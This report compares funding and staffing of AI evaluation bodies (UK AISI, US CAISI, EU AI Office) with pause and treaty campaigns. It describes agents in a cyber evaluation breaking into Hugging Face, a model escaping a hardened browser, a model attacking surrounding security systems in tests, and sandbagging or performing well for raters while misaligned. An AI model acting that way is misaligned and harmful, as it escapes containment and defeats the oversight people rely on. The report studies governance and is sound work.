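# Funding and staffing of evaluation-based AI governance compared with pause and treaty advocacy

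## The two approaches and how their money can be counted

Evaluation-based governance and pause and treaty advocacy both aim to limit the dangers of advanced artificial intelligence (AI). Evaluation-based governance relies on evaluations, which test AI systems for abilities and tendencies relevant to serious harm. Companies and governments then set safeguards based on the results. Pause and treaty advocacy consists of campaigns to stop or suspend development of the most capable systems, usually through a binding international agreement. Many of these campaigns call for a permanent ban on superintelligence, meaning an AI system far more capable than humans at nearly all intellectual work.

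Governments, foundations and private donors pay for this work. The organisations' budgets are hard to compare, partly because a testing laboratory and a lobbying campaign spend money on very different things, and partly because some organisations publish audited accounts while others publish only a grant announcement or a fundraising appeal.

### From a test result to a safeguard

OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, went through the whole evaluation sequence publicly in August and September 2026 with GPT-6 Astra, a frontier model (one of the most capable general-purpose AI models of its time). OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) had already set High and Critical thresholds for dangerous capabilities in biology and chemistry, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement. A model at the High level needs safeguards before release, and one at the Critical level also needs them during development,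 even if OpenAI doesn't plan to release it. In cybersecurity, a model is Critical if it can find and exploit previously unknown flaws in many well-defended real-world systems without human help, or if it can plan and carry out new kinds of attack on such systems when given only a general goal. The framework calls for a halt to further development until OpenAI has specified safeguards adequate to the Critical level.

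On 7 August, in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026), OpenAI announced that it could not rule out the Critical level for Astra. It paused any internal work on the model that did not yet meet stricter security controls. On 1 September, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) gave the results of further testing. Astra scored 100% on ExploitBench, a benchmark for turning known vulnerabilities into working attacks. Because those problems might have been in Astra's training data, OpenAI built a second set from 20 serious flaws disclosed more recently. During that test, Astra found and used two unreported vulnerabilities. In sessions led by human experts, it also broke out of a hardened browser and ran commands on the host computer. OpenAI concluded that Astra was its first Critical model.

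The company had meanwhile delayed parts of Astra's development and release. It trained the model to refuse more attempts to extract forbidden cyber help (91.5% of requests in its tests, compared with 59% for the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol), added monitoring that can stop unauthorised actions, and reserved the most advanced cyber functions for a small group of testers. Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026) reported that these measures can also mistake legitimate work for misuse and stop it. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) accompanied the release on 3 September, less than four weeks after the first announcement.

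One delay in those months was a response to an accident rather than a threshold. OpenAI paused some frontier training for two weeks because agents running one of its cyber evaluations had broken into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. The later decision about GPT-6.1 Astra fits the evaluation pattern better. *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns* (Beaumont, 2026) reports that OpenAI held the model back because, in the words of its head of safety systems, it "didn't quite meet the bar". According to OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026), by November the company required a safety review before a model could move from research to internal use and from there to the public.

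The weakness is that one company wrote the threshold, tested against it and judged its own safeguards. OpenAI's leadership may overrule the internal group that advises on these decisions, although a board committee oversees them. OpenAI can also change the threshold. Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) reported in August that the company was revising the framework while applying it to Astra. Much of the outside money for evaluation-based governance pays for a check on this arrangement. That check can come from safety institutes, which are government bodies that test advanced models and advise on their risks, or from third-party evaluators, which are testing organisations outside both the developer and the government. OpenAI promised in August to work with government agencies and selected safety organisations to test Astra. Legislators can go further and make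 a voluntary threshold compulsory.

### From persuasion to a treaty

In *Preventing extinction from ASI on a $50M yearly budget*, Miotti, Amadori and Alfour explain how the work of ControlAI, a campaign group active in Britain, the United States and Canada, is meant to lead to a ban on artificial superintelligence (ASI). They reason backwards from the ban, which needs a coalition of countries strong enough to bring reluctant states in. Executive branches negotiate such agreements, and they respond to legislators, voters, colleagues and the news. The campaign therefore starts by briefing lawmakers and advertising to the public.

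The campaigners' central claim is that ignorance is the main obstacle, since most of the lawmakers they meet have never heard anyone explain the risk of extinction in plain terms. They acknowledge that a ban would require countries to slow improvements in general-purpose AI and give up economic and military advantages, so they want concern about extinction to spread throughout society before governments face the choice. The final step is an agreement that states can enforce, which in practice requires a way for each party to check that the others have stopped.

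In Britain, Labour MP Alex Sobel introduced a bill on 8 September 2026 to prohibit the development, deployment and operation of superintelligence. Three days later, ControlAI published a letter in which more than 70 MPs and peers asked Prime Minister Andy Burnham to support the bill and to use the country's G20 presidency to pursue an international agreement. Stan (2026) reported in *70 UK lawmakers want a superintelligence ban, No 10 says no* that the government does not support the bill.

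In the United States, Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced more detailed proposals in late September, as companion bills summarised in The Standard's *Democrat calls for AI development pause and superintelligence ban*. The House version covers systems trained with at least 10²⁵ computing operations. Developers could not train or modify such systems until a new Department of Artificial Intelligence was fully staffed and had safety rules in place, and superintelligence would remain illegal after that. Both bills went to committee, and the Trump administration has ruled out even mandatory licensing of new models. Sanders intends to reintroduce his bill when the new Congress meets in January, according to TechRadar's *Bernie Sanders claims AI is an 'unprecedented threat' and 'national emergency'*.

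Pause and treaty advocacy has won over some legislators in two countries, but neither country's executive. OpenAI's sequence needed the consent of only one company and took weeks. A treaty needs several governments to agree, but it would also bind developers who ignore voluntary thresholds. Astra went on sale once its safeguards satisfied OpenAI, whereas under a permanent ban no test result would allow anyone to build superintelligence.

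### How hard alignment is, and whether danger gives warning

Which of these approaches would help depends heavily on how hard alignment is, meaning how hard it is to make advanced AI reliably do what its developers intend. Nobody knows the answer. Anthropic, the leading AI developer that makes the Claude models, described three scenarios in *Core views on AI safety* (2023). In the optimistic scenario, existing training methods are largely sufficient, and the main risks are misuse and social disruption. In the intermediate scenario, catastrophe is plausible, but a large scientific and engineering effort can prevent it. In the pessimistic scenario, nobody can control a system that is broadly more capable than people, so nobody should build one. Anthropic wrote that its role in the pessimistic scenario would be to gather evidence of the danger and sound the alarm, and that a slightly less bleak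 case could call for halting AI progress while safety research continued.

In *Ten Levels of AI Alignment Difficulty*, Martin (2023) turned this range into a scale with easy, intermediate and hard regions. Each level corresponds to the technique that would be enough to align a transformative system. At level 1, AI follows the common-sense meaning of its instructions by default. At level 2, developers need to train it on human ratings of its behaviour, and at level 3 they need AI ratings too.

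For anyone who pays for testing, the important change comes after level 3. From there on, *Ten Levels of AI Alignment Difficulty* assumes that a system which understands its situation, and performs well enough to earn perfect ratings, has probably learned to show its raters what they want to see, so its good behaviour is no longer good evidence that it is aligned. Levels 4 to 6 add AI-assisted supervision and tools for inspecting a model's internal workings. At level 7, systems routinely defeat these methods too, though researchers can still contain the systems and run experiments. From level 8, dangerous behaviour appears too suddenly for experiments to help, and at level 10 alignment is impossible in principle.

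These levels are conjecture, and readers objected to them early. Joseph Bloom pointed out that many of the underlying ideas were not based on observations of real systems, and Martin agreed that the scale is better suited to people in governance and strategy than to describing reality. Another commenter, johnswentworth, disputed the order. He argued that if researchers can test a dangerous system in isolation without the system noticing, they can see whether it misbehaves, and that a world where this works is a fairly easy one. Who is right depends on whether systems behave the same way in tests as they do in use.

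A separate question is whether danger gives a warning sign, meaning observable evidence that arrives early enough to act on. Mateusz Bagiński described a future in which alignment methods work well past human level and then slowly fail, when the economy already depends on the systems and nobody can withdraw them. He placed this at level 8 or above. Martin thought it could happen at level 2, because people would have had a chance to notice, whereas the higher levels come with "far less warning". Bagiński's case is a good reason to keep the two questions apart, because a slow, visible failure can still come too late to reverse. Anthropic warned that signs of a pessimistic scenario "may be sudden and hard to spot".

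In one of the Astra tests, OpenAI gave its models extremely hard cyber tasks and a tempting chance to attack the surrounding security systems instead. GPT-5.6 Sol, without its production safeguards, tried this in 56% of tests and Astra in none. Astra's result is real progress if alignment is easy, but much weaker evidence if alignment is hard, because a deceptive model that recognised the trap would also hold back. OpenAI's framework treats sandbagging, in which a model performs differently under evaluation than in real conditions, as a subject for further research. Positive findings are more reliable, because a model that breaks out of a hardened browser must be able to do so, whatever its inclinations.

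Campaigners take the uncertainty as a reason not to wait. Miotti (2026), in *Governments Must Prohibit Superintelligent AI While We Still Can*, argues for a prohibition now "instead of waiting for another warning shot". But a government that has seen no convincing evidence has little reason to accept the drawbacks of a ban. Martin's scale also allows for a hard scenario in which rigorous testing proves the danger and creates the will to stop. Money for evaluations may therefore help bring about a halt, so it is risky to infer a funder's beliefs directly from its budget.

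### Sorting the organisations

This report classifies organisations by what they publicly ask for. Those that ask for tests, standards or safeguards tied to test results count under evaluation-based governance, and those that ask for a pause, a ban or a treaty count under advocacy. The classification does not depend on the private opinions of staff or on an organisation's methods. Methods overlap, since campaign groups also publish research and testing organisations also talk to legislators.

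Some proposals combine the two approaches. The Sanders and Casar bills would lift the general pause once safety rules exist, but the pause would come before any test and the ban on superintelligence would be permanent, so campaigning for them counts as pause advocacy. According to People Matters' *OpenAI proposes limits on superintelligence to preserve human control*, OpenAI later proposed industry-wide limits on how far AI may surpass human abilities, which could rise as confidence in safety techniques grows. Because those limits would depend on evidence, the proposal is a form of evaluation-based governance.

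Groups that both assess developers and campaign for a ban are harder to classify. If their accounts separate the two programmes, each programme's money is counted under the matching approach. If not, all of the group's money is listed as mixed, and the ratio should be calculated twice, with the mixed money counted first on one side and then on the other. Both totals exclude governance research that recommends neither test-based rules nor a halt. They also exclude developers' spending on their own tests, because the comparison covers governments, independent organisations and their funders.

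### Counting the money and the staff

The totals use each organisation's annual spending where available and awards otherwise. They never include fundraising targets. ControlAI's $50 million, for example, is the yearly budget the group would like to have. Miotti and colleagues call it a very rough estimate that could be anywhere between $30 million and $80 million, and their team had fewer than 15 people in 2025. Including the target would credit the advocacy side with money that nobody has given.

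A multi-year award is split equally across its years, so $6 million over three years counts as $2 million a year. Awards with no known term are left out of the annual totals. Each dollar counts once, under the organisation that finally spends it, so a foundation's grant to a testing organisation counts only as the testing organisation's spending.

This report measures staff in full-time equivalents (FTEs) where possible, because a headcount treats two half-time employees the same as two full-time ones. One FTE is one person's full-time work for a year. Where an organisation publishes only a headcount, the figure is labelled as a headcount. Amounts in pounds or euros are converted to dollars at a rate stated beside the figure. Each figure is also labelled as audited if an independent auditor has checked it, self-reported if it is the organisation's own statement, or estimated if someone has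 inferred it from partial information such as staff numbers and typical salaries.

One award shows how much can go wrong without these rules. In October 2024, METR's *New Support Through The Audacious Project* announced about $38 million for Canary, a joint evaluation project of METR and RAND. METR is a non-profit that tests AI systems for dangerous capabilities, and RAND is an American policy research institute. The Audacious Project, a group of donors based at the conference organisation TED, had raised the money. About $17 million of it was for work at METR.

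Of the $38 million, $17 million is for METR and about $21 million is for work elsewhere. Adding METR's share to its yearly spending would count money twice, because METR's accounts already record the award as spending when METR uses it. The announcement gives no term for the award. METR's share would come to about $5.7 million a year over three years or $3.4 million a year over five, but adding either figure to METR's annual spending would also count money twice.

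## The UK AI Security Institute

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), formerly the AI Safety Institute, tests advanced AI models and researches their risks. It is part of the government, and until a reorganisation in 2026 it belonged to the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT). Ministers have announced £100 million, £240 million and £120 million at various times for the institute or its predecessor, but none of these sums is a yearly budget.

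### From the Taskforce to the 2026 Budget

AISI grew out of the Frontier AI Taskforce, which the government announced in April 2023 with an initial £100 million in funding. The Taskforce did safety research, looked for uses of AI in public services and worked to strengthen Britain's own AI capabilities. According to DSIT's *Introducing the AI Safety Institute* (2023), the last two jobs stayed with the department's policy staff when the Taskforce became the AI Safety Institute in November 2023. The £100 million therefore probably didn't all go on testing. DSIT also promised to repeat the Taskforce's 2024–25 funding every year for the rest of the decade, as long as the institute still needed that much, but it didn't give the amount.

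DSIT initially allocated the AI Security Institute (AISI) £66.0 million for the 2025–26 financial year (April 2025 to March 2026), and AISI's website still listed that amount as its funding per financial year in June 2026. DSIT's *Supplementary Estimate 2025-26*, the revised budget it put to Parliament, gives a figure of £69.0 million. The £69.0 million is planned research and development spending, not actual spending, and DSIT provided the figure as background information rather than as a firm commitment.

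The same table shows nothing for 2024–25. DSIT says this is because AISI "was established at the start of 2025-26", but it had opened in November 2023. AISI most likely had no budget line of its own until 2025–26, in which case its first 17 months of spending would have been recorded under the department's other programmes.

The £240 million covers the four years from April 2026, though it is sometimes mistaken for a running total. Civil Service World's *Spending Review* reported it in June 2025 as AISI's share of £2 billion for the government's AI action plan, and Highways Magazine gave the period of that plan as 2026–27 to 2029–30. DSIT's annual report (2026) listed the £240 million under the research settlement for the same four years. Split equally, that settlement alone would have given the institute £60 million a year, 13% less than planned for 2025–26 even before inflation.

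On 24 October 2026, HM Treasury's *Chancellor unveils Britain's ambitious plan for AI* (2026) announced an additional £120 million for AISI, and Professional Security's *Budget comments* (2026) confirmed that the sum was in the Budget. The Treasury did not say what period the money covers, although it did for the new funding for its AI Economics Institute (£23 million over three years). If AISI receives the £120 million over the three full years left in the settlement, its annual budget will rise by £40 million to about £100 million. Because the period is unknown, the annual total excludes this money.

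Besides AISI's funding, the Budget gives £100 million to a separate AI Biosecurity Lab and £40 million to a National Agentic Security Unit, which will investigate incidents involving rogue AI agents. The timing of the package seems to have been a response to months of security incidents during model tests, which The Straits Times' *Britain pledges more funding to guard against AI risks* gives as background. Two days before the announcement, governments and companies had taken websites offline because AI models had uncovered critical flaws in PHP, a widely used programming language.

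The table converts the yearly amounts at an assumed rate of $1.35 to the pound. All the figures are self-reported, and none is audited spending.

| Period | Amount in pounds | Per year | Per year in dollars |
|---|---|---|---|
| Taskforce, from 2023 | £100 million | No yearly split | Not counted |
| 2025–26, initial allocation | £66.0 million | £66.0 million | $89 million |
| 2025–26, revised plan | £69.0 million | £69.0 million | $93 million |
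| 2026–27 to 2029–30 | £240 million | £60 million | $81 million |
| October 2026 addition | £120 million | No known term | Not counted |

### Staff, computing and grants

DSIT reported that AISI had grown to more than 100 technical staff by the end of the 2025–26 financial year, and AISI's website gave the same number in June 2026. Both figures are headcounts, not full-time equivalents, and exclude policy, operations and strategy staff, so the institute's total staff is larger.

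DSIT doesn't break down the £69.0 million into pay, computing and grants. Dividing it by 100 technical staff gives £690,000 each, which is several times any likely government salary. Technical pay is therefore probably less than half of the budget, with the rest going to other staff, computing, outside contracts and grants.

AISI's budget may not include all of its computing. The institute has priority access to a national programme of supercomputers worth more than £1.5 billion, including the AI Research Resource. The Resource's best-known machine, Isambard-AI in Bristol, opened in July 2025. AI researchers across the country share these machines, so the £1.5 billion should not be counted as AISI spending. But a testing organisation without this access would have to buy its computing commercially, so AISI may be able to do more with each pound of its budget than a charity could.

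The grants are better documented. Computer Weekly's *UK government unveils AI safety research funding details* described a programme of Systemic Safety Grants worth £8.5 million, with £4 million for about 20 projects in its first phase. In March 2025 the government opened a £5 million Challenge Fund for research on problems such as AI misuse and the failure of critical systems. The largest scheme is the Alignment Project, which the government launched in July 2025 with more than £15 million.

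### The Alignment Project

Evaluations only measure models, whereas alignment research is meant to change how models behave. As early as 2023, DSIT gave a reason for funding both when it wrote that evaluations may have fundamental limits and that testing alone could not make AI development safe.

The project gives researchers money, access to computing and mentoring from AISI's scientists. By the AI Impact Summit in India in February 2026, its funding had grown to more than £27 million. The UK government's *OpenAI and Microsoft join UK's international coalition to safeguard AI development* put OpenAI's contribution at £5.6 million and announced the first grants, to 60 projects in eight countries. Other supporters include Microsoft, Amazon Web Services and Anthropic, as well as public bodies in Britain, Canada and Australia and philanthropic funders such as Schmidt Sciences. A second round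 of grants was due to open that summer.

This money counts towards neither side's total, because it pays for neither test-based rules nor a campaign to halt AI development. But it is hard to separate from AISI's budget, because companies, foundations and foreign governments supply part of the £27 million and the announcement doesn't give the number of years the grants will run. Subtracting the whole fund from the 2025–26 budget of £69.0 million would leave £42 million. That would remove too much for grants while still counting AISI's own researchers who work on alignment or on control, which means overseeing systems that may be somewhat misaligned. The £69.0 million is best treated as an upper limit on what AISI's budget contributed to evaluation that year.

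### Company money and independence

OpenAI is paying about a fifth of a fund led by AISI, the government body that tests its models. The contribution equals only about 8% of AISI's planned 2025–26 budget and is meant for outside researchers, so AISI's testers don't depend on it for their wages. OpenAI's vice-president of research, Mia Glaese, argued in the government's announcement that the hardest alignment problems need independent teams with different assumptions and approaches. That is a good reason for a company to fund outside research, but it leaves open who should distribute the money.

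The announcement doesn't describe any rule that separates donors from the choice of projects, or from AISI's testing. It names an expert advisory board, most of whose members work at universities, although one is a research scientist at Google DeepMind. The nearest thing to an official answer on independence came in 2023, before OpenAI's donation, when DSIT wrote that government had a key role in providing "external evaluations independent of commercial pressures". DSIT also argued that developers' own safety research had no common standard of quality, and that only governments could run evaluations on national security issues.

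Other ties to AI companies probably put more pressure on that independence than the £5.6 million does. OpenAI and Anthropic have offered the new Biosecurity Lab up to £200 million in AI credits, many times what OpenAI gave the Alignment Project. The government is also a possible customer. When ministers renamed the institute in February 2025, the government published a statement in which Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, looked forward to Claude's use in British public services and to further work with AISI on testing. Ministers therefore have commercial and industrial reasons to stay on good terms with the companies whose products their institute examines, though none of this shows that any company has influenced a test result.

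AISI also depends on the companies it tests. It can't test an unreleased model unless the developer gives it access, and the developers' original promise of access to the Taskforce was voluntary. A company that disliked a result could offer less time or weaker access for its next model. The institute also recruits from these companies. Its chief technology officer, Jade Leung, used to lead OpenAI's governance team. People who know how the developers work are useful to a testing body, and few of them have spent their careers elsewhere.

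### Access and results

Funding AISI gives the government access to models before their public release. DSIT reported that AISI had tested more than 30 of the most advanced models and had access agreements with the major developers. In June 2026, a minister told the House of Lords that AISI was one of only a handful of organisations with access to Anthropic's Mythos and Fable models before their release, and that this access had helped to identify risks in advance, according to the debate transcript in Westminster Brief's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026).

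AISI published its broadest set of findings in 2025 as the *Frontier AI Trends Report*. According to a summary by the technology news site DIGIT, the best models' success rate on apprentice-level cyber tasks rose from under 9% in 2023 to around 50% in 2025. That year a model also completed an expert-level cyber task for the first time, one that could require up to ten years of human experience. In software engineering, models could finish hour-long tasks more than 40% of the time, up from less than 5% two years earlier. AISI also found that models could outperform researchers with doctorates on tests of scientific knowledge and help non-experts succeed at laboratory work.

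These results gave ministers a measured trend. Before that, they had mostly had companies' own claims. AISI estimated that the length of some cyber tasks that models could complete without human direction was doubling roughly every eight months. The figures were soon out of date. By September 2026, OpenAI's Astra was finding and using unreported vulnerabilities, which is far beyond an apprentice's work. An institute that tracks the most capable models has to keep paying for new and harder tests to measure what they can do.

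Cyber risk remained a large part of AISI's work in 2026. In a ministerial answer that June, published in Parallel Parliament's *Artificial Intelligence*, the government said AISI was working with developers and the National Cyber Security Centre to strengthen the protections on AI models. AISI's testing therefore has a benefit that published scores don't show, because developers can fix the weaknesses it finds before anyone exploits them.

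Part of AISI's budget supports evaluation work outside the institute. AISI gives away Inspect, its software for running evaluations, so universities and charities that use it don't have to build their own. DSIT calls Inspect an international reference point.

### No power to block a release

AISI tests models and can warn a developer or a minister about them, but it can't stop a model's release, and it leaves safeguards to others. DSIT wrote in 2023 that the institute was "not a regulator" and would not be responsible for release decisions. The institute would not certify any system as safe, and its evaluations would not be pass-or-fail tests.

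Parliamentarians have asked more than once whether this would change. Asked about statutory powers, Clark (2025) said in *AI Security Institute* that existing regulators should oversee most AI systems at the point of use. Three months later, a peer asked about binding regulatory functions, and Lloyd (2025), in *AI Security Institute*, answered by describing the institute's research into serious risks.

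Anneliese Dodds, a Labour MP, argued against this arrangement in a Commons debate in May 2026. She said AISI's analysis of models before release had not prevented Grok, the chatbot from Elon Musk's company xAI, from producing more than 3 million sexualised images. The minister had just answered another MP by pointing to rules that apply once a system is in use, and to new powers over chatbots in the Crime and Policing Act 2026. Dodds' example doesn't show that AISI missed the problem, because its testers would have had no legal means of blocking Grok's release even if they had predicted the images.

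One argument for keeping the institute weak is that a developer may be franker with researchers than with officials who can ban its product. DSIT hoped in 2023 that the institute could act as a trusted intermediary, because competition law and trade secrets make companies reluctant to share safety information with one another. But AISI's influence depends on persuading developers and ministers to act, and it is likely to be weakest with a company that has already decided to take the risk.

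### What the change of name did

Peter Kyle, then the technology secretary, announced on 14 February 2025 that the AI Safety Institute would become the AI Security Institute. Kyle (2025) told the Commons science committee by letter that the new name better reflected a focus on serious risks with security implications, such as chemical and biological weapons, cyber attacks, fraud and child sexual abuse. The institute gained a team on criminal misuse and closer ties with the national security services. The government also said in a written statement that the institute would test open and closed models from any country (Parallel Parliament, 2025).

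Kyle insisted that "the work of the AI Security Institute won't change". TechRadar's *UK renames AI Security Institute, drops "safety" in pivot to cybersecurity* interpreted the new name more narrowly, since "safety" had also covered misinformation and AI's effects on society. The original remit did include biased outputs, discrimination, privacy and effects on democracy. Some of this social agenda has survived, as AISI's website now lists human influence and societal resilience among its example research areas, but it no longer lists bias and discrimination there.

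The institute's remit has included the risk that people lose control of advanced systems since 2023. AISI studies whether models can deceive or manipulate people, copy themselves and carry out AI research without human help. When it changed its name, the institute therefore moved away from everyday social harms much more than from the dangers that also worry pause campaigners.

AISI faced a larger disruption in July 2026, when Andy Burnham's new government decided to disband DSIT. According to Computer Weekly, the crossbench peer Lionel Tarassenko warned that such a reorganisation would take 12 months, long enough for three generations of frontier models, and asked for assurances that AISI would not lose momentum. The change also makes AISI's funding harder to track, because a different department will presumably have to account for the institute's 2026–27 spending.

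Liam Byrne, who chairs Parliament's Business and Trade Committee, wanted AISI's evidence for an inquiry into AI and the future of the workforce. In *Business and Trade Committee meeting* (Byrne, 2026), he complained to AISI's director, Henry de Zoete, that the committee had asked for a meeting in July and had waited almost two months for a response. AISI then offered a date when Parliament would not be sitting, and Byrne asked for a new date by 15 September.

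## The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation and the EU AI Office

The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) has about $10 million a year to test frontier models before their release, but it can't require a developer to change anything. Since 2 August 2026, the European Commission's AI Office has had the power to demand access to a model, restrict its sale in the EU and fine its provider, but it has limited capacity to test models itself.

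CAISI belongs to the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the Commerce Department's measurement agency. It began under President Biden as the US AI Safety Institute. In June 2025, *Statement from U.S. Secretary of Commerce Howard Lutnick* announced its conversion into a "pro-innovation, pro-science" centre. It became the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI) in autumn 2026, after an executive order of 29 September told agencies to write "super intelligence" instead of "artificial intelligence". According to Arnold & Porter's *What's In A Name?* (2026), the two terms have the same legal meaning for now, so the new name doesn't narrow the centre's work.

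### What Congress has provided

CAISI's basic funding has not grown since its first budget. FedScoop's *CAISI would benefit from more resources, OSTP director tells lawmakers* put it at $10 million in fiscal 2026 (October 2025 to September 2026), the same as in the two previous years. The explanatory statement for the fiscal 2026 law, quoted by Federal Budget IQ, sets aside at least $55 million for NIST's AI research, of which "up to" $10 million is for CAISI. The same deal directed NIST to evaluate American and Chinese AI capabilities, according to MeriTalk's *Congress Unveils $180B ‘Minibus’ Funding Deal*.

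CAISI also has a $10 million loan from the Technology Modernization Fund, a federal fund for technology projects. Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need* spread the loan over two years and put CAISI's 2026 funding at about $15 million. If CAISI repays the loan out of later appropriations, counting both in full would count some money twice. The annual total therefore uses $10 million for CAISI, with $15 million as the upper figure.

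The loan helps to explain why journalists disagree about how much less funding CAISI has than the UK's AISI. ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety are reporting to the White House* (2026), an Associated Press story, put CAISI's budget at about one-eighth of AISI's, while Transformer put AISI's funding at almost six times CAISI's. The first ratio matches AISI's average settlement of $81 million a year divided by $10 million, and the second matches its 2025–26 allocation of $89 million divided by $15 million.

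For fiscal 2027, the Trump administration asked to raise CAISI's funding from $11.0 million to $28.0 million, according to *NIST Budget Update* (Gates and Szakal, 2026), presented in June. The $11.0 million is slightly more than the $10 million that Congress named, possibly because it includes other NIST money. The increase would pay for testing commercial systems for cyber, chemical and biological threats, and for analysing frontier models from China.

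The administration wanted this increase alongside a cut to NIST's laboratory programmes as a whole, from $843.9 million to $729.2 million. A House version of the budget gave the laboratories $725.4 million. Congress could still give CAISI the full $28 million, but it would have to cut other NIST research.

Congress had not settled the matter by late November 2026. On 12 November, the Senate Appropriations Committee (2026) released its draft of the bill that funds the Commerce Department. By 24 November, according to Akin's *The Midterms Reset The FY27 Appropriations Endgame* (2026), the House had passed three of the twelve regular spending bills and the full Senate had passed none. CAISI was operating under a stopgap law that Trump had signed on 3 September. The law kept most programmes at fiscal 2026 levels until 11 December, according to The Trucker's *Surface transportation among projects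 funded by new CR signed by Trump* (2026). Democrats will control Congress from January, and the senator in line to lead the appropriations committee wanted another short extension, which would leave the decision to the new majority.

### Bills that would authorise more

Bills in Congress would authorise larger sums, but Congress would still have to appropriate the money separately. The bill closest to passing is H.R. 9363, sponsored by Representative Jay Obernolte, a California Republican. It would write CAISI into law and authorise $20 million a year. The House science committee approved it unanimously in June.

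Obernolte thinks CAISI will eventually need closer to $100 million a year. FedScoop reported that he offered an amendment for that amount but withdrew it because nobody yet knew what CAISI would need. Transformer attributed the lower figure to House rules, which stop a bill from authorising more than a ceiling set by the appropriations committee, in this case $20 million. A separate discussion draft, the Great American AI Act, also includes the $100 million figure. It had little chance of passing in the 2025–26 Congress because most Democrats objected to how far it would override state AI laws.

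A larger budget has support on both sides. Zoe Lofgren, the science committee's senior Democrat, said she would have backed the $100 million amendment. Michael Kratsios, the president's science adviser, told the committee in July that CAISI could "certainly benefit from more resources". His main concern was recruitment, since people who can test frontier models earn far more at private companies. He wanted to attract them to government for limited periods.

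The legal status the bill would give CAISI may matter as much as the money. CAISI's current duties aren't written into law, so an administration can drop them without Congress. The bill would make them harder to remove and order a study of whether CAISI should leave NIST and gain more authority. The Great American AI Act would go further by having CAISI license private auditors of frontier models. Developers would have to hire a licensed auditor but could ignore its recommendations.

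### Staff, leadership and tests

Transformer reported that AISI has more than three times CAISI's staff. If that comparison used AISI's published headcount of just over 100 technical staff, CAISI would have about 30 people. The number would be higher if the comparison covered all of AISI's employees. CAISI employs some well-known specialists, including its head of AI safety, Paul Christiano, who formerly led alignment work on OpenAI's models.

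CAISI has struggled to keep a director. In April 2026 the White House removed Collin Burns, a former Anthropic researcher, four days after he took the job. His successor, Chris Fall, resigned after about three months. According to Financial Express' *Who is Arvind Raman?* (2026), the Commerce Department gave no reason for Fall's departure and made Arvind Raman acting director. Raman also runs NIST, so he directs CAISI only part-time.

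CAISI has nevertheless done a good deal of testing. In May 2026 it announced new agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI and said it had completed more than 40 evaluations, some on still-unreleased models. Developers often give it versions with their safeguards reduced or removed. This is important for measuring danger, because a model that refuses a harmful request may still be able to carry it out. Specialists from other agencies take part through the TRAINS Taskforce, and the agreements allow testing in classified settings.

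The public can see less and less of this work. In May the Commerce Department removed a description of the three agreements from its website without explanation, and in June the administration stopped CAISI from publishing its assessments of models. In August members of Congress began asking why. OpenAI, whose models CAISI tests, has urged policymakers to give the centre more money and support.

Some evidence suggests that AISI's larger budget produces more. OpenAI's documentation for GPT-5.6 and Anthropic's for Mythos and Fable listed several vulnerabilities found by AISI and none found by CAISI. But developers choose what to publish about their models, and classified findings would not appear there, so the comparison is stronger evidence that AISI's work is visible than that CAISI has failed.

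### Decisions at the White House

The US government has restricted frontier models, though CAISI seems to have had little part in the decision. In June 2026 the Commerce Department imposed export controls on Anthropic's Mythos and Fable. CAISI appears to have tested a model a few days before it went offline, and Fall reportedly received a briefing on its capabilities. Yet Transformer attributed the outcome to a struggle for influence among presidential advisers, cabinet members and business leaders. The site's main funder is Coefficient Giving, a foundation that also funds evaluation. However, sources other than critics of the administration have also reported CAISI's weak position.

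CNA's *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* relayed a report in The Information that the administration planned to move three senior CAISI officials to the White House, where they would report to Kratsios and to Sean Cairncross, the national cyber director. A White House official said CAISI's leadership needed to be closer to White House decision-making on AI because of coordination problems with the Commerce Department.

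This plan emerged two weeks after the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which Trump and the leaders of six technology companies signed on 29 September. The companies promised internal evaluations, audits by an outside firm and reviews by their boards. CBS News' *Trump announces formation of AI "Super Intelligence Force"* reported that Trump then created a task force led by Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, and three other officials. None of the four comes from CAISI. The accord is voluntary, but Arnold & Porter noted that such promises can gradually affect what courts and regulators expect of reasonable companies, including those that didn't sign.

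By 8 November the administration had not said how it would check whether the companies kept their promises. CAISI's allocation was still $10 million, and two former officials told the Associated Press that its staff had recently been asked to report informally to a White House office. Critics feared that political appointees would suppress or soften findings that embarrassed the industry. Others thought that closeness to the president could bring CAISI more attention and money. Both could happen, with officials using the results more and the public seeing fewer of them.

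### The EU's power to enforce

The EU's AI Act places legal duties on providers of general-purpose AI models. The strictest duties apply to models with "systemic risk", which the Act presumes when training a model takes more than 10²⁵ computing operations, the same number as in the House bill for a pause. Providers of these models must evaluate them, reduce serious risks, report serious incidents and protect the models from theft. The duties began to apply in August 2025, a year before the Commission could enforce them.

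The Commission, acting through the AI Office, can now request documents and other information from a provider. A request must state its legal basis and purpose, set a deadline and warn the provider about fines for incorrect, incomplete or misleading answers. If the information isn't enough to judge whether the provider is complying, the AI Office can evaluate the model itself or appoint independent experts to do so. It can also evaluate a model to investigate systemic risk, particularly after an alert from the scientific panel that advises it. For either purpose, the Commission can demand access to the model and its source code.

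If the Commission finds a problem, it can require the provider to comply with the Act. If an evaluation raises a serious and substantiated concern about systemic risk, the Commission can order measures to reduce the risk. It can also require a provider to restrict a model's availability, withdraw it or recall it. Fines can reach 3% of the provider's worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, so a company with a turnover of €20 billion could be fined up to €600 million. The EU's Court of Justice can cancel, reduce or increase a fine.

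CAISI has none of these powers. A developer that refuses CAISI access breaks at most a voluntary agreement, but the AI Office can fine a developer for the refusal alone. The AI Act doesn't, however, require a model to pass a government test before it goes on sale. Providers must notify the Commission within two weeks of meeting the systemic-risk threshold, and they do most of the testing themselves. Providers of models that were on the market before August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply.

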